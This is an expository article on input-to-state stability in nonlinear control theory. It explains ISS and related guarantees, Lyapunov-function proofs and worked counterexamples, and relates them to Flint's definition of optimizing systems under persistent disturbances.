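# Input-to-state stability: staying near a target while disturbances keep acting

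## Convergence to a target, and disturbances that do not stop

Input-to-state stability is a property of some systems that face continuing outside disturbances. Wherever it starts, a system with this property ends up within a certain distance of a target. The smaller the disturbance, the smaller that distance, and with no disturbance the system converges to the target. Eduardo Sontag, a mathematician at Rutgers University, introduced the notion in 1989. In *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, Mironchenko (2024) writes that it has since become the dominant idea of stability in nonlinear control theory, with uses from robotics to systems biology.

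Input-to-state stability builds on asymptotic stability, an older idea that goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 thesis. Asymptotic stability concerns systems that nothing disturbs after the start.

### State, equilibrium and basin

When a marble is released in a bowl, you need only its current position and velocity to predict where it will go. These make up its *state*, the quantities that, along with any disturbance, determine how the system will evolve. If the bowl is filled with thick syrup, the marble creeps and its position determines its velocity, so its state is just its position x, measured from the bottom.

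The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the rate of change of the state, dx/dt = f(x). Near the bottom of a smooth bowl the pull back is roughly proportional to the distance, so the rule is

dx/dt = −ax, with a > 0.

An *equilibrium* is a state where the rate of change is zero, here x = 0. Nearby states need not move toward an equilibrium; a marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at one, but rolls away if nudged. The equation has the solution x(t) = exp(−at)·x(0), so the distance to the bottom halves every 0.35 time units if a = 2, and every 0.07 if a = 10.

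This equilibrium is *asymptotically stable*, which means that states starting near it stay near it and also converge to it. Convergence does not imply staying near. For example, suppose a clock hand only moves clockwise, slows down as it nears twelve, and stops there. It converges to twelve from every starting position, but if it starts just past twelve, it travels the whole way round first, so twelve is attractive but not stable.

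The set of starting states that converge to the target is its *basin of attraction*. For dx/dt = −ax with a > 0, the basin is the whole line, and the stability is *global*. For dx/dt = −x + x³, it is only the interval between −1 and 1. Beyond those points the cubic term is larger in magnitude than the linear term, and the state grows without bound in magnitude.

For most systems, nobody can write down the solution, but Lyapunov found a way to prove convergence without it. His method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a function V(x) that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every trajectory. For the marble in syrup, V can be the height above the bottom of the bowl. For the equation dx/dt = −ax, V can be x². The chain rule then gives dV/dt = 2x·(−ax) = −2ax², which is negative everywhere except at the target, so x converges to the target.

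For the global version, V must also lie between two increasing functions of the distance that start at zero and grow without bound. Otherwise, in two or more dimensions, V could keep falling while the state went to infinity. *A compendium of comparison function results* (Kellett, 2014) proves that these conditions suffice. The proof uses the two functions to bound V's rate of decrease in terms of V alone, which implies that V tends to zero, and then uses them again to show that the distance does too.

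### A disturbance at every moment

Now shake the bowl and never stop. The equation becomes

dx/dt = −ax + d(t),

where the disturbance d may vary however it likes so long as its size never exceeds D. Since d is a speed and a is a rate per unit of time, D/a is a distance, and it turns out to be the distance that matters. At distance |x| the bowl pulls the marble back at speed a|x|, while the disturbance can drive it outward at speed D at most. The pull wins whenever |x| is greater than D/a.

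To get an exact bound, multiply the equation by exp(at) and move the term in x to the left. The left side is then the derivative of exp(at)·x(t). Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by exp(at) gives

x(t) = exp(−at)·x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−a(t−s))·d(s) ds.

So a push at time s still counts at time t, but with a weight that has decayed exactly as the influence of the start decays. Replace d(s) by its worst value D. The weights add up to (1 − exp(−at))/a, which is less than 1/a, and therefore

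|x(t)| ≤ exp(−at)·|x(0)| + D/a.

The first term, which depends on the initial state, fades over time and leaves the second, which depends on the disturbance. Göksu works through the same steps for linear systems of any dimension in lecture slides.

With D = 1 and a start at distance 4, the bound comes to:

| Time | Bound, a = 2 | Bound, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
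| 2 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Residual D/a | 0.50 | 0.10 |

No smaller residual would be correct for every allowed disturbance, because the state converges to exactly D/a when d is constant at D. At time 0 the bound is larger than necessary, because the last step of the derivation dropped the factor 1 − exp(−at). When d(t) = sin(2t) and a = 2, the state never converges and ends up oscillating with an amplitude of about 0.35.

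Even so, the bound holds for every starting point and every disturbance of size at most D, including one chosen by an adversary who watches the marble. It also implies that if the disturbance fades to zero, so does the error, because we can restart the clock at a late time T and apply the same bound with D replaced by the largest disturbance after T. As T grows, that largest disturbance shrinks to zero.

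All of this was easy to show because the equation is linear. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, lists four questions about a system that is globally asymptotically stable when undisturbed but is now subject to bounded disturbances: whether the solution exists for all time, whether it stays bounded, whether a small disturbance produces a small error, and whether a vanishing disturbance produces a vanishing error. The answers are all yes for linear systems, but not in general.

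The standard counterexample, which appears in Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, is

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·d.

With d = 0 this is the syrup equation with a = 1, which is very stable. But if d stays at 1, the right side becomes x² − x + 1, which is never below 3/4 and grows like x², so a state that starts at the target reaches infinity in about 2.4 time units. Even a disturbance that shrinks to zero can make the state grow without limit. With d(t) = 1/√(2t + 2) and a start at √2, the state is √(2t + 2).

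This equation can arise in ordinary control design, when an engineer cancels the awkward term in dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u with a feedback rule for u and some error d then enters u. Subtracting a further x in the feedback rule changes the result to dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, where the cubic term outweighs the effect of any bounded disturbance once |x| is large. Both designs are globally asymptotically stable without disturbances, so both would pass a test that only checked recovery from a starting error.

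### Comparison functions and the size of a signal

In a nonlinear system the start need not fade exponentially, and the lasting error need not be proportional to the disturbance. Control theorists therefore state their bounds with *comparison functions*, which keep the shape of the marble's bound and drop the particular formulas. José Massera used the first of them in 1956 and Wolfgang Hahn named and extended them in 1959 and 1967, according to Kellett, who gives these definitions:

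- A function α(r), for r ≥ 0, is of class K if it is continuous, zero at zero and strictly increasing.
- It is of class K∞ ("K-infinity") if it also grows without bound. The function r/a is of class K∞, whereas r/(1 + r) is only of class K, since it never reaches 1.
- A function σ(t) is of class L if it is continuous, strictly decreasing, and tends to zero as t grows.
- A function β(r, t) is of class KL if it is of class K in r for each fixed t, and of class L in t for each fixed r > 0. The marble's fading term, exp(−at)·r, is one.

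Global asymptotic stability then fits on one line. There is a function β of class KL such that, from every start and at every later time,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t).

Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, points out that the KL bound contains both halves of the earlier definition. Setting t = 0 on the right gives a bound on the overshoot that shrinks with the starting distance, and letting t grow gives attraction. The clock hand fails the first half because no such overshoot bound exists for it. For every β of class KL there are two K∞ functions α₁ and α₂ such that β(r, t) ≤ α₂(α₁(r)·exp(−t)), so a KL bound amounts to exponential decay once distances are suitably rescaled.

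We also need a single number for the size of a whole disturbance signal. The usual choice is its peak, written ‖d‖∞, which is the smallest number that |d(t)| exceeds at most on a set of times of total length zero. If d has several components, |d(t)| is its Euclidean length. This definition ignores a spike at an isolated instant, which changes no integral and so cannot move the state. The peak doesn't reflect how long a disturbance stays large. A disturbance that reaches its maximum for a millisecond has the same ‖d‖∞ as one that stays at that level for a year.

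In this notation, the marble satisfies |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖∞), with β(r, t) = exp(−at)·r and γ(s) = s/a. A system is input-to-state stable if it satisfies a bound of this form for some β of class KL and some γ of class K. The function γ is called the *gain*.

### Pushes during the process

Engineers have used such bounds for decades to describe controllers. The question here is whether they also describe optimization as Alex Flint (2020) defines it in *The ground of optimization*. Flint wanted a definition that would cover a computer minimizing a function, a crew building a house and a tree growing to full height, without first having to decide which part of the system is the optimizer. He defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from anywhere in a broad basin, "despite perturbations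 during the optimization process".

Flint identifies these systems with dynamical systems that have one or more attractors. Configurations are states, the small set is the target, and the basin is the basin of attraction. Most of the definition translates directly in this way, but its last clause is harder to translate.

Flint's leading example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on the function (x² − 2)², starting from a guess of 1. Someone uses a debugger to overwrite the current guess while the loop is running, and the program still eventually reaches 1.41421. In the other main examples, someone removes walls from a half-built house one night or cuts a branch off a tree. Each of these disturbances happens once and then stops. A single disturbance, whatever its size, only moves the system from one state to another. If the new state is still in the basin,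 it is a new starting point, and asymptotic stability already guarantees convergence from there.

If we knock the marble with a = 2 to the right by 1 unit once per time unit, it slides back to about 0.16 between knocks, then jumps to 1.16, and repeats this for ever. If we split each knock into ten knocks of 0.1, spread evenly over the time unit, the marble stays between 0.45 and 0.55. As the knocks get smaller and more frequent, both ends of that range approach 0.5, which is D/a for a steady push of 1. An endless series of pushes therefore acts as a persistent disturbance.

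The square-root program behaves the same way. Flint's code uses a step size of 0.001. If some fault adds 0.001 to the guess on every pass through the loop, the guess settles near 1.473 instead of 1.414, where the program's correction cancels the fault. The slope there stays above the threshold at which the program stops, so the loop runs indefinitely. The guess stays close to the right answer but does not converge to it.

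A persistent disturbance can also drive a system away from its target even if the system recovers from any single disturbance of the same size. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x + x³, the basin lies between −1 and 1, so the state returns to the target after any single displacement of less than 1. But a constant disturbance of 0.4 pushes the state from the target out of the basin, because the 0.4 exceeds the strongest restoring speed anywhere inside it, about 0.385. The width of the basin would not have revealed this. Flint proposes to measure robustness by the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb perturbations and by the size of those perturbations, but not by how often they occur or how long they last.

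The clause therefore has at least two readings. If perturbations are occasional, with time to recover in between, then asymptotic stability with a large basin is enough to satisfy the definition. But the wording also allows perturbations that never stop. If the vandal returns to the building site every night, the crew may never finish the house, though it may stay close to finished for years. The definition doesn't specify whether this still counts as moving towards the target, or whether it should instead be described by a distance from the finished house that depends on how many walls disappear each night.

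## Choosing which guarantee to ask for

A builder whose site is vandalized every night could still give the owner several kinds of guarantee. He could promise that after a year the house will never again be more than ten walls short. He could promise that a little vandalism will cause only a small shortfall, and that promise could cover any amount of vandalism or only up to twenty walls a night. Or he could promise a finished house if the vandalism eventually dies out. Control theory defines a version of each guarantee. They differ in which starting states and disturbances they cover, and in whether the error shrinks along with the disturbance.

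The definitions below use the system dx/dt = f(x, d). The target, x = 0, is an equilibrium when d = 0, and f is smooth enough that each initial state x(0) and disturbance d determine exactly one solution.

### Bounds of fixed size

A system is *ultimately bounded* if there is a distance b and, for every starting radius r, a time T(r) such that

|x(0)| ≤ r implies |x(t)| ≤ b for all t ≥ T(r).

For the marble with a = 2 and D = 1, any b above 0.5 works. The bound holds from every start, but only after T(r), and the state may swing far out before then. The value of b also stays the same if the disturbance weakens or stops. For example, without a disturbance, dx/dt = x − x³ is ultimately bounded with b = 1.1, but its equilibrium at 0 is unstable, and solutions from every other start converge to 1 or −1.

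*Practical stability* comes from a 1961 book by the mathematicians Joseph LaSalle and Solomon Lefschetz. Their motive was that an aircraft may oscillate around a course that is unstable in the mathematical sense and still fly well enough. The engineer chooses a set Q of acceptable states, a smaller set Q₀ of starting states and a ceiling D on the disturbance. The system is practically stable for that choice if

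x(0) in Q₀ and ‖d‖∞ ≤ D imply x(t) in Q for all t ≥ 0.

This guarantee keeps the state inside Q from the first moment, which matters if leaving Q even briefly would be dangerous. It doesn't require the state to approach the target, and it either holds or fails for one set of numbers. Asymptotic stability does not imply it. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, a constant disturbance of 0.4 drives the state out of the target's basin, and no bounded Q works with D = 0.4.

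Later authors mostly use the term for systems with a parameter that the designer can tune. Such a system is *semi-globally practically stable* if, for every large radius R and small radius δ, some setting of the parameter (and every more extreme setting) gives

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + δ whenever |x(0)| ≤ R,

with β of class KL. Take dx/dt = −kx + x³ + d, where k is a feedback gain and D = 1. Inside radius R the cubic term cancels at most R² of the gain, so the lasting error is at most 1/(k − R²). To bring every start within 10 of the target to within 0.1 of it, k = 110 is enough. The word "semi-global" reflects that no single k works for all starts, although for any given R some k does. Optimizers that can only measure their cost usually come with a guarantee of this kind.

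### Bounds that shrink with the disturbance

Input-to-state stability, or ISS, is the bound from the previous section, with β of class KL and γ of class K, for every start and every bounded disturbance:

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖∞).

Input-to-state stability (ISS) gives an ultimate bound for each disturbance level D. Any b above γ(D) is such a bound, and γ(D) shrinks to zero as D does. For an ISS system, the answer to all four of Dashkovskiy's earlier questions is yes.

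The definition only requires that some γ exists, so an ISS system can still be very sensitive. *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties* (Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag, 2011) gives dx/dt = −x³ + d as a simple ISS system. Under a constant disturbance d, x settles at the cube root of d. A disturbance of 1000 therefore causes an error of only 10, but a disturbance of 0.001 causes an error of 0.1, a hundred times the disturbance.

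ISS also has to hold for disturbances of every size, and many systems fail only because of that. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, study algorithms that tolerate moderate errors and may become unstable under large ones. For these they use *small-disturbance ISS*, which has the same bound, from every start, but only for disturbances below a ceiling D₀:

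|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖d‖∞) whenever ‖d‖∞ < D₀.

Here γ only needs to be defined on the interval from 0 to D₀, and it may go to infinity as the disturbance approaches D₀. The definition guarantees nothing for disturbances above D₀. If D₀ is infinite, the definition becomes ordinary ISS.

*Local ISS* restricts the initial state as well, requiring the same bound only when |x(0)| ≤ r₀ and ‖d‖∞ ≤ D₀, for some positive r₀ and D₀. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + x² + d, with initial states below 1/2 in size and disturbances below 1/4. With d constant at 0.24, the state moves from the target to 0.4 and stays there. At d = 0.26, the right side is positive for every x, so there is no equilibrium and the state goes to infinity.

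*Integral ISS* keeps all starts and all disturbance sizes, but replaces the peak of the disturbance with its accumulated amount:

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(|d(s)|) ds,

where α and γ are of class K∞. If the integral stays finite for ever, the state converges to the target, however violent the disturbance was at its worst. Under a disturbance that never lets up, the integral grows without limit and the bound eventually becomes useless.

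According to Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, a robot arm motivated much of the work on integral ISS. The arm turns about a pivot while its hand slides in and out, and a standard controller pulls both towards a desired position. If the desired position is constant, the arm reaches it. But certain bounded, moving commands cause a nonlinear resonance in which the motion grows without limit, so the arm isn't ISS when the command is treated as the disturbance. Sontag uses the arm's mechanical energy to show that it is integral ISS. Many commands do no harm, and integral ISS gives one precise sense in which the controller is still a reasonable design.

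### Choosing the target and the distance

The target can be a closed set A instead of a single point. Each bound then uses |x|_A, the distance from x to the nearest point of A, in place of |x|. A state that starts in A must stay in A while nothing disturbs it.

The system dx/dt = x − x³ + d is not ISS with respect to 0, because it leaves 0 even without a disturbance. But take A to be the interval from −1 to 1. Outside it, the state returns at a speed of at least twice its distance from A, so

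|x(t)|_A ≤ exp(−2t)·|x(0)|_A + D/2,

and the system is ISS with respect to A. The distance to 0 then satisfies an ISS bound with an extra constant, here 1. Control theorists call a bound with such a constant *practical ISS*, and Sontag notes that it is equivalent to ISS with respect to some bounded, closed target set. Enlarging the target can therefore turn a failed guarantee into a valid one, at the price of any information about where in A the state will be. If A is unbounded, the state can also stay close to A while going to infinity along it, so we have to check separately that the solution exists for all time.

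Ordinary distance from the target can be a poor measure when some states are forbidden. Suppose an algorithm adjusts the gain k of a controller u = −kx for the system dx/dt = x + u. The algorithm's state is k, which must stay above 1 for the controlled system to return to zero. For the usual quadratic cost, the best value is 1 + √2, about 2.41. The gains 1.01 and 3.82 are both about 1.4 away from it, but a small disturbance can push k below 1 from 1.01 and not from 3.82.

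To deal with such cases, Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, replaces the distance with a *size function*. If X is the open set of allowed states and x̄ the target, a size function ω is continuous on X, zero at x̄, positive elsewhere, and tends to infinity whenever the state approaches the boundary of X or goes to infinity. One formula, due to the mathematician Jaroslav Kurzweil, is

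ω(x) = max{ |x − x̄|, 1/dist(x, ∂X) − 2/dist(x̄, ∂X) },

where dist(x, ∂X) is the distance to the boundary. Near the target this equals the ordinary distance. In the example, the gain 3.82 has size 1.41 and the gain 1.01 has size 98.6. An ISS bound on ω then guarantees that the state never leaves the allowed region, since ω would have to become infinite on the way out.

Sontag proves that any two size functions for the same region and target bound each other through K∞ functions, so the choice between them affects β and γ but not whether a system is ISS. The same construction works for a target set A, with ω equal to zero exactly on A. If a point of X is asymptotically stable and attracts all of X, topology requires X to be a smoothly deformed copy of the whole space. No smooth feedback law can give a robot on a floor with a pillar in the middle such a resting point, because its region has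 a hole.

### Several definitions of the same property

The ISS bound is a less arbitrary choice than it may look. One could instead drop β, set no deadline for the state to settle, or ask only that it reach the neighbourhood of the target at some point, but Sontag and Wang (1996) proved in *New characterizations of input-to-state stability* that several such variations are equivalent to ISS.

The best known of their results splits ISS into two simpler properties. The target must be stable when d = 0, in the sense that states starting near it stay near it. And the system must have an *asymptotic gain*, a function γ of class K such that, for every start and every bounded disturbance,

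lim sup |x(t)| ≤ γ(‖d‖∞) as t → ∞.

The left side is the largest distance to which the state keeps returning in the long run. ISS easily implies both properties, since setting d = 0 gives the first and letting β decay to zero gives the second. The converse is hard to prove, and Sontag calls it surprising. The asymptotic gain property doesn't limit how long the state takes to settle, so settling times could grow without bound across the infinitely many possible disturbance signals. The theorem shows that this can't happen and that a single β works for every signal.

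Stability without a disturbance can't be left out, because the clock hand from the previous section converges from every start and still isn't stable. But if the asymptotic gain comes with a deadline that depends only on the starting radius and the desired accuracy, stability follows. A state that starts close enough to the target stays close until the deadline by continuity, and afterwards because of the gain. The clock hand has no such deadline, because it slows down near twelve and so takes longer to come round the closer to twelve it starts.

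Dashkovskiy and colleagues list an even weaker condition that, together with stability at d = 0, is equivalent to ISS. For some ρ of class K, the state only has to come within ρ(‖d‖∞) of the target at some time, or get arbitrarily close to that distance. Alone, this condition would let the state move away again, even to infinity.

In 1995, Sontag and Wang published a characterization of ISS based on how strong a disturbance the system can resist at each distance from the target. Suppose the disturbance may depend on the state in any way, as long as |d| ≤ ρ(|x|). The system is ISS exactly when, for some ρ of class K∞, it is globally asymptotically stable under all such disturbances, with the same β for all of them. Such a ρ is called a *margin of stability*. For the marble, ρ(r) = ar/2 works, since the pull toward the bottom is a|x| and the disturbance can cancel at most half of it. In the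 counterexample dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·d, a disturbance of size |x|/(x² + 1) can cancel the pull completely. This size never exceeds 1/2 and falls to zero far from the target, so the system has no K∞ margin.

Cui and colleagues prove a similar result for small-disturbance ISS in discrete time. Their margin only has to be of class K, so it may level off at a finite value, which is then the ceiling D₀.

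ISS is also equivalent to a bound on accumulated error by accumulated disturbance:

∫₀ᵗ γ₁(|x(s)|) ds ≤ κ(|x(0)|) + ∫₀ᵗ γ₂(|d(s)|) ds,

with all three functions of class K∞. Engineers had long used the quadratic version of this for linear systems. If we bound the current error by the accumulated disturbance instead, we get integral ISS, which is strictly weaker.

Sontag argues that a mathematical notion is likely to be useful if it is natural, and that having many equivalent forms is a sign of this. The equivalences are useful in practice because verifying the easiest form also proves the others. They also make it less likely that ISS is an accident of how Sontag first wrote it down. But they don't determine which guarantee an application needs. Integral ISS has nearly as many equivalent forms, and many systems satisfy only one of the two properties. The equivalences also concern only whether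 suitable functions exist. The γ generally differs from one form to another, so an engineer who needs a number still has to work it out for the bound in question.

### Changing coordinates

For linear systems engineers usually ask for more than ISS, namely a linear gain bound:

|x(t)| ≤ c·exp(−λt)·|x(0)| + c·‖d‖∞.

The marble with a = 1 satisfies this with c = λ = 1. Now describe the same marble by z = x³. Under a constant disturbance D it settles at x = D, so z = D³. No constant c makes D³ ≤ cD for every D, and the linear gain bound fails, even though the marble is moving exactly as before. The ISS bound survives with different functions. Since (p + q)³ ≤ 4p³ + 4q³ for nonnegative p and q, cubing the bound on x gives

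|z(t)| ≤ 4·exp(−3t)·|z(0)| + 4D³.

Sontag derives the definition of ISS from the linear gain bound by requiring that notions of stability not depend on the choice of coordinates. The change of coordinates may be nonlinear, as long as it is continuous in both directions and keeps the target at zero. After any such change, a state's distance from the target lies between two K∞ functions of its original distance. Substituting these into the linear bound produces the ISS bound. Asymptotic stability meets Sontag's requirement but exponential stability does not, as Dashkovskiy and colleagues point out.

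There is a partial converse. Lars Grüne, Fabian Wirth and Sontag proved that every ISS system satisfies, in suitable coordinates, the quadratic energy bound

∫₀ᵗ |x(s)|² ds ≤ |x(0)|² + ∫₀ᵗ |d(s)|² ds.

The proof uses tools from work on the Poincaré conjecture and does not cover systems with exactly four or five state variables. Apart from those cases, an ISS system is one that behaves like a well-damped linear system when we measure its state and disturbance on the right scales.

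This freedom to change coordinates is useful when we want to know whether a system is robust at all, since the answer shouldn't depend on whether someone recorded a variable or its cube. But when we need to know whether a drill stays within two millimetres of a mark, the coordinates are fixed, and a linear gain bound, where one exists, is more useful than ISS alone.

### Three systems that separate the guarantees

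Each of the following systems is globally asymptotically stable when d = 0, and none of them is ISS.

In dx/dt = −x + xd, the disturbance multiplies the state. The solution is x(t) = x(0)·exp(−t + ∫₀ᵗ d(s) ds). With d constant at 2 this is x(0)·exp(t), which grows without limit, so the system is not ISS. But taking logarithms gives

ln(1 + |x(t)|) ≤ ln(1 + exp(−t)·|x(0)|) + ∫₀ᵗ |d(s)| ds,

which is an integral ISS bound. If d equals 2 for three time units and then stops, the state grows twentyfold and then decays back to the target. The system is also small-disturbance ISS, for example with D₀ = 1/2, because the state then decays at least as fast as exp(−t/2).

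Two surveys give different tests for integral ISS in systems of the form dx/dt = (A + d₁A₁ + … + dₘAₘ)x + Bd, where A and the Aᵢ are matrices. Sontag requires only A to be stable, meaning that solutions of dx/dt = Ax converge to zero. Dashkovskiy and colleagues also require every Aᵢ to be stable. This example shows that Sontag's test is the correct one, because A = −1 is stable and the logarithmic bound holds even though A₁ = 1 is unstable.

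In dx/dt = −x/√(1 + x²) + d, the disturbance adds to the motion, but the pull toward the target levels off. It is close to |x| near the target and approaches 1 far away. If d is constant and below 1, the state settles where the two balance, at

x = d/√(1 − d²).

The balance point is 0.75 for d = 0.6 and about 7 for d = 0.99. At d = 1 there is no balance point, and the state drifts outward forever. The system is therefore small-disturbance ISS with D₀ = 1. Sontag's example dx/dt = −arctan(x) + d behaves the same way, with D₀ = π/2.

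Even below the ceiling, recovery can be very slow. If d stays at 0.99, the pull exceeds the disturbance by at most 0.01, so a state that starts at 100 needs more than 9,000 time units to come down to 10. The definition of small-disturbance ISS allows this because it sets no minimum rate at which β must fade.

In dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + d, the pull toward zero is strongest at distance 1, where it equals 1/2, and then weakens roughly as 1/|x|. With d constant at 0.1, the pull and the disturbance balance at two points, about 0.1 and 9.9. The state converges to 0.1 from any start below 9.9 and grows without bound from any start above it. A smaller disturbance only moves this threshold further out, to about 1,000 for d = 0.001. However tightly the disturbance is bounded, the state can still grow without bound from some starts, so the system is not small-disturbance ISS. Dashkovskiy and colleagues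 use the same system with d = 1, where the state grows without bound from every start, to show that integral ISS does not imply ISS. The system is integral ISS because |x| grows no faster than |d| and the pull always acts to reduce it.

A disturbance that fades to zero can also make this system diverge. If the state starts at 1 and d(t) = 1/(2√(1 + t)) + √(1 + t)/(2 + t), the state at time t is √(1 + t). This disturbance fades too slowly for its integral to be finite.

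Cui and colleagues give a discrete analogue,

x_{k+1} = x_k − 2x_k/(1 + x_k²) + w_k,

where w is the disturbance. They show that ln(1 + x²) decreases at every step if w = 0, so the system is globally asymptotically stable. Far out, however, the correction is only about 2/x, and a small constant disturbance outweighs it. For w = 0.1 the point of no return is just below 20.

In continuous time, neither small-disturbance ISS nor integral ISS implies the other. The system with the weakening pull is integral ISS but not small-disturbance ISS. The system dx/dt = −x + x³·max(|d| − 1, 0) is small-disturbance ISS but not integral ISS. Disturbances up to size 1 have no effect on it, but with d = 3 a solution starting at x = 1 goes to infinity in finite time, while the accumulated disturbance is still finite.

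### What asymptotic stability already provides

If the target is asymptotically stable without disturbances, the system is locally ISS, meaning that the ISS bound holds for starts within some distance r₀ of the target and disturbances up to some size D₀. This applies even to the counterexample dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·d. With d constant at 0.1, it has the same two balance points as the system with the weakening pull, about 0.1 and 9.9, and any start between them leads to 0.1. The bound fails only for larger disturbances or more distant starts. However, knowing that the target is asymptotically stable doesn't give values for r₀ and D₀, and both can be very small.

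In continuous time, global asymptotic stability without disturbances does not imply integral ISS. With d = 1, the counterexample's state reaches infinity while the accumulated disturbance is still finite. Angeli, Sontag and Wang (1999) show in *Further Equivalences and Semiglobal Versions of Integral Input to State Stability* that a system is integral ISS exactly when it has this stability and its state stays bounded under every disturbance whose accumulated total, after rescaling by some γ, is finite.

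The extra condition is unnecessary in discrete time, where David Angeli proved in 1999 that integral ISS is equivalent to global asymptotic stability of the undisturbed system. One reason is that the state of a discrete-time system can't reach infinity in a finite number of steps. Each disturbance therefore has only a finite effect, and γ can be made steep enough to account for it.

This means that proving integral ISS for an algorithm that runs in steps adds nothing to a proof of global asymptotic stability. Cui and colleagues' discrete system is integral ISS by Angeli's theorem, but it still diverges under a constant disturbance of 0.1 if it starts at 20.

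### A decision table

ISS is usually the guarantee to ask for when it holds, because it implies ultimate boundedness for every disturbance level as well as the small-disturbance, local and integral versions. Checking whether the state stays inside a particular region also requires actual values of β and γ. If ISS fails, it is useful to check next how the pull toward the target behaves far from it. A pull that levels off may still allow small-disturbance ISS, but one that fades to zero does not. All of these guarantees assume the worst disturbance of a given size. For random noise without a fixed peak, noise-to-state stability uses the noise covariance instead.

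| What you need | Guarantee to ask for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the target after a single disturbance | Asymptotic stability, global if any start is possible | The error under disturbances that continue |
| An error that eventually stays below a fixed tolerance | Ultimate boundedness | The overshoot, and whether weaker disturbances cause smaller errors |
| A state that never leaves a given safe set | Practical stability in LaSalle and Lefschetz's sense | Whether the state approaches the target |
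| An error that tuning can make as small as you like | Semi-global practical stability | What the tuning costs, and starts outside the chosen radius |
| An error that shrinks with the disturbance, for every start and every bounded disturbance | ISS | How large the gain is and how fast the start fades |
| The same, when you know a ceiling on the disturbance | Small-disturbance ISS | Everything above the ceiling |
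| The same, when the system always operates near the target | Local ISS | Distant starts and large disturbances |
| Recovery from disturbances that may be violent but have a finite total | Integral ISS, or in discrete time just global asymptotic stability | The error under a disturbance that never fades |
| A state that must stay inside an open region | Any of the ISS guarantees, with a size function as the distance | The ordinary distance, until you convert the bound |

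## Proving the guarantee with a Lyapunov function

The marble's ISS bound came from solving its equation. A Lyapunov function V can establish ISS without a solution, much as it establishes asymptotic stability. For ISS, V only has to fall when the state is far from the target compared with the size of the disturbance. Close to the target, even a weak disturbance can push the state outward, so V may rise there.

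### The procedure

Take dx/dt = f(x, d), with the target at x = 0 and a disturbance whose size never exceeds D.

1. Pick a candidate V that is smooth and lies between two K∞ functions of the distance: α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|).
2. Differentiate V along the disturbed dynamics, which gives dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x, d). The disturbance stays in the formula as an unknown.
3. Find a function χ of class K such that V falls, at a definite rate, whenever |x| ≥ χ(|d|).
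4. Read off the level set that traps the state. The set where V ≤ α₂(χ(D)) contains every state within χ(D) of the target, so V is falling everywhere on its boundary and outside it. The state enters this set, or comes as close to it as you like, and cannot leave it again.
5. Convert the level into a distance. Inside the set, |x| is at most α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(D))), and this function of D is the gain.

V can fall while the distance to the target grows, so the state may leave the ball of radius χ(D) after entering it. Step 4 therefore needs a level set of V. The natural choice for V is often the energy for a mechanical system and the function being minimized for an optimizer.

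Here is the procedure for dx/dt = −x − x³ + d with V = x²/2. Step 2 gives

dV/dt = −x² − x⁴ + xd ≤ −|x|·(|x| + |x|³ − |d|).

So V falls whenever |x| + |x|³ is greater than |d|, but close to equality it falls arbitrarily slowly. To get a definite rate, keep half of the pull in reserve. If |x| + |x|³ ≥ 2|d|, the disturbance cancels at most half of the pull, and

dV/dt ≤ −(x² + x⁴)/2 ≤ −V.

Let s be the solution of s + s³ = 2D. The level sets of V are intervals around zero, so steps 4 and 5 lose nothing, and

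|x(t)| ≤ max{ exp(−t/2)·|x(0)|, s }.

For D = 10, the lasting error is at most 2.59. A constant disturbance of 10 leaves an error of 2, because 2 + 2³ = 10, so the bound is about 1.3 times the actual error. The ratio is nearly 2 for very small disturbances and about 1.26 (the cube root of 2) for very large ones.

A smaller reserve gives a tighter bound but a slower guaranteed recovery. With 1.1 in place of 2, the error bound drops to 2.07 and the fading term becomes exp(−t/11). The real system doesn't face this trade-off. Let s now solve s + s³ = D. Whenever |x| is above s, it shrinks at a speed of at least |x| + |x|³ − s − s³, which is at least |x| − s. Therefore

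|x(t)| ≤ exp(−t)·|x(0)| + s,

with the exact lasting error and a faster recovery than either version of the proof. This shortcut relies on there being only one state variable. With several, you usually have to accept some loss.

### Two forms of the condition

The condition in step 3 is the *implication form*. For some α₃ of class K,

|x| ≥ χ(|d|) implies dV/dt ≤ −α₃(|x|).

Many papers use the *dissipation form* instead, with α and σ of class K∞:

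dV/dt ≤ −α(V) + σ(|d|).

Here V is like stored energy that drains at rate α(V) while the disturbance adds to it at a rate of at most σ(|d|). A function that meets the requirements of step 1 and either condition is called an *ISS-Lyapunov function*.

The dissipation form implies the implication form by the same factor of two. When α(V) ≥ 2σ(|d|), the disturbance term σ(|d|) cancels at most half of α(V), so dV/dt ≤ −α(V)/2. Conversely, the implication form already gives the dissipation inequality for states beyond χ(|d|). The remaining states form a bounded region, on which dV/dt + α(V) has a finite maximum that depends only on |d| and vanishes when d = 0. Any K∞ function at least as large as this maximum can serve as σ. If α₃ levels off, V must first be replaced with a steeper function of itself, so that the decrease grows without limit. For instance, replacing V with exp(V) − 1 turns ln(1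 + x²) into x².

According to Dashkovskiy and colleagues, every ISS system has a V with dV/dt ≤ −V + σ(|d|). Then V(t) ≤ exp(−t)·V(0) + σ(D), which is the marble's bound with V in place of the distance.

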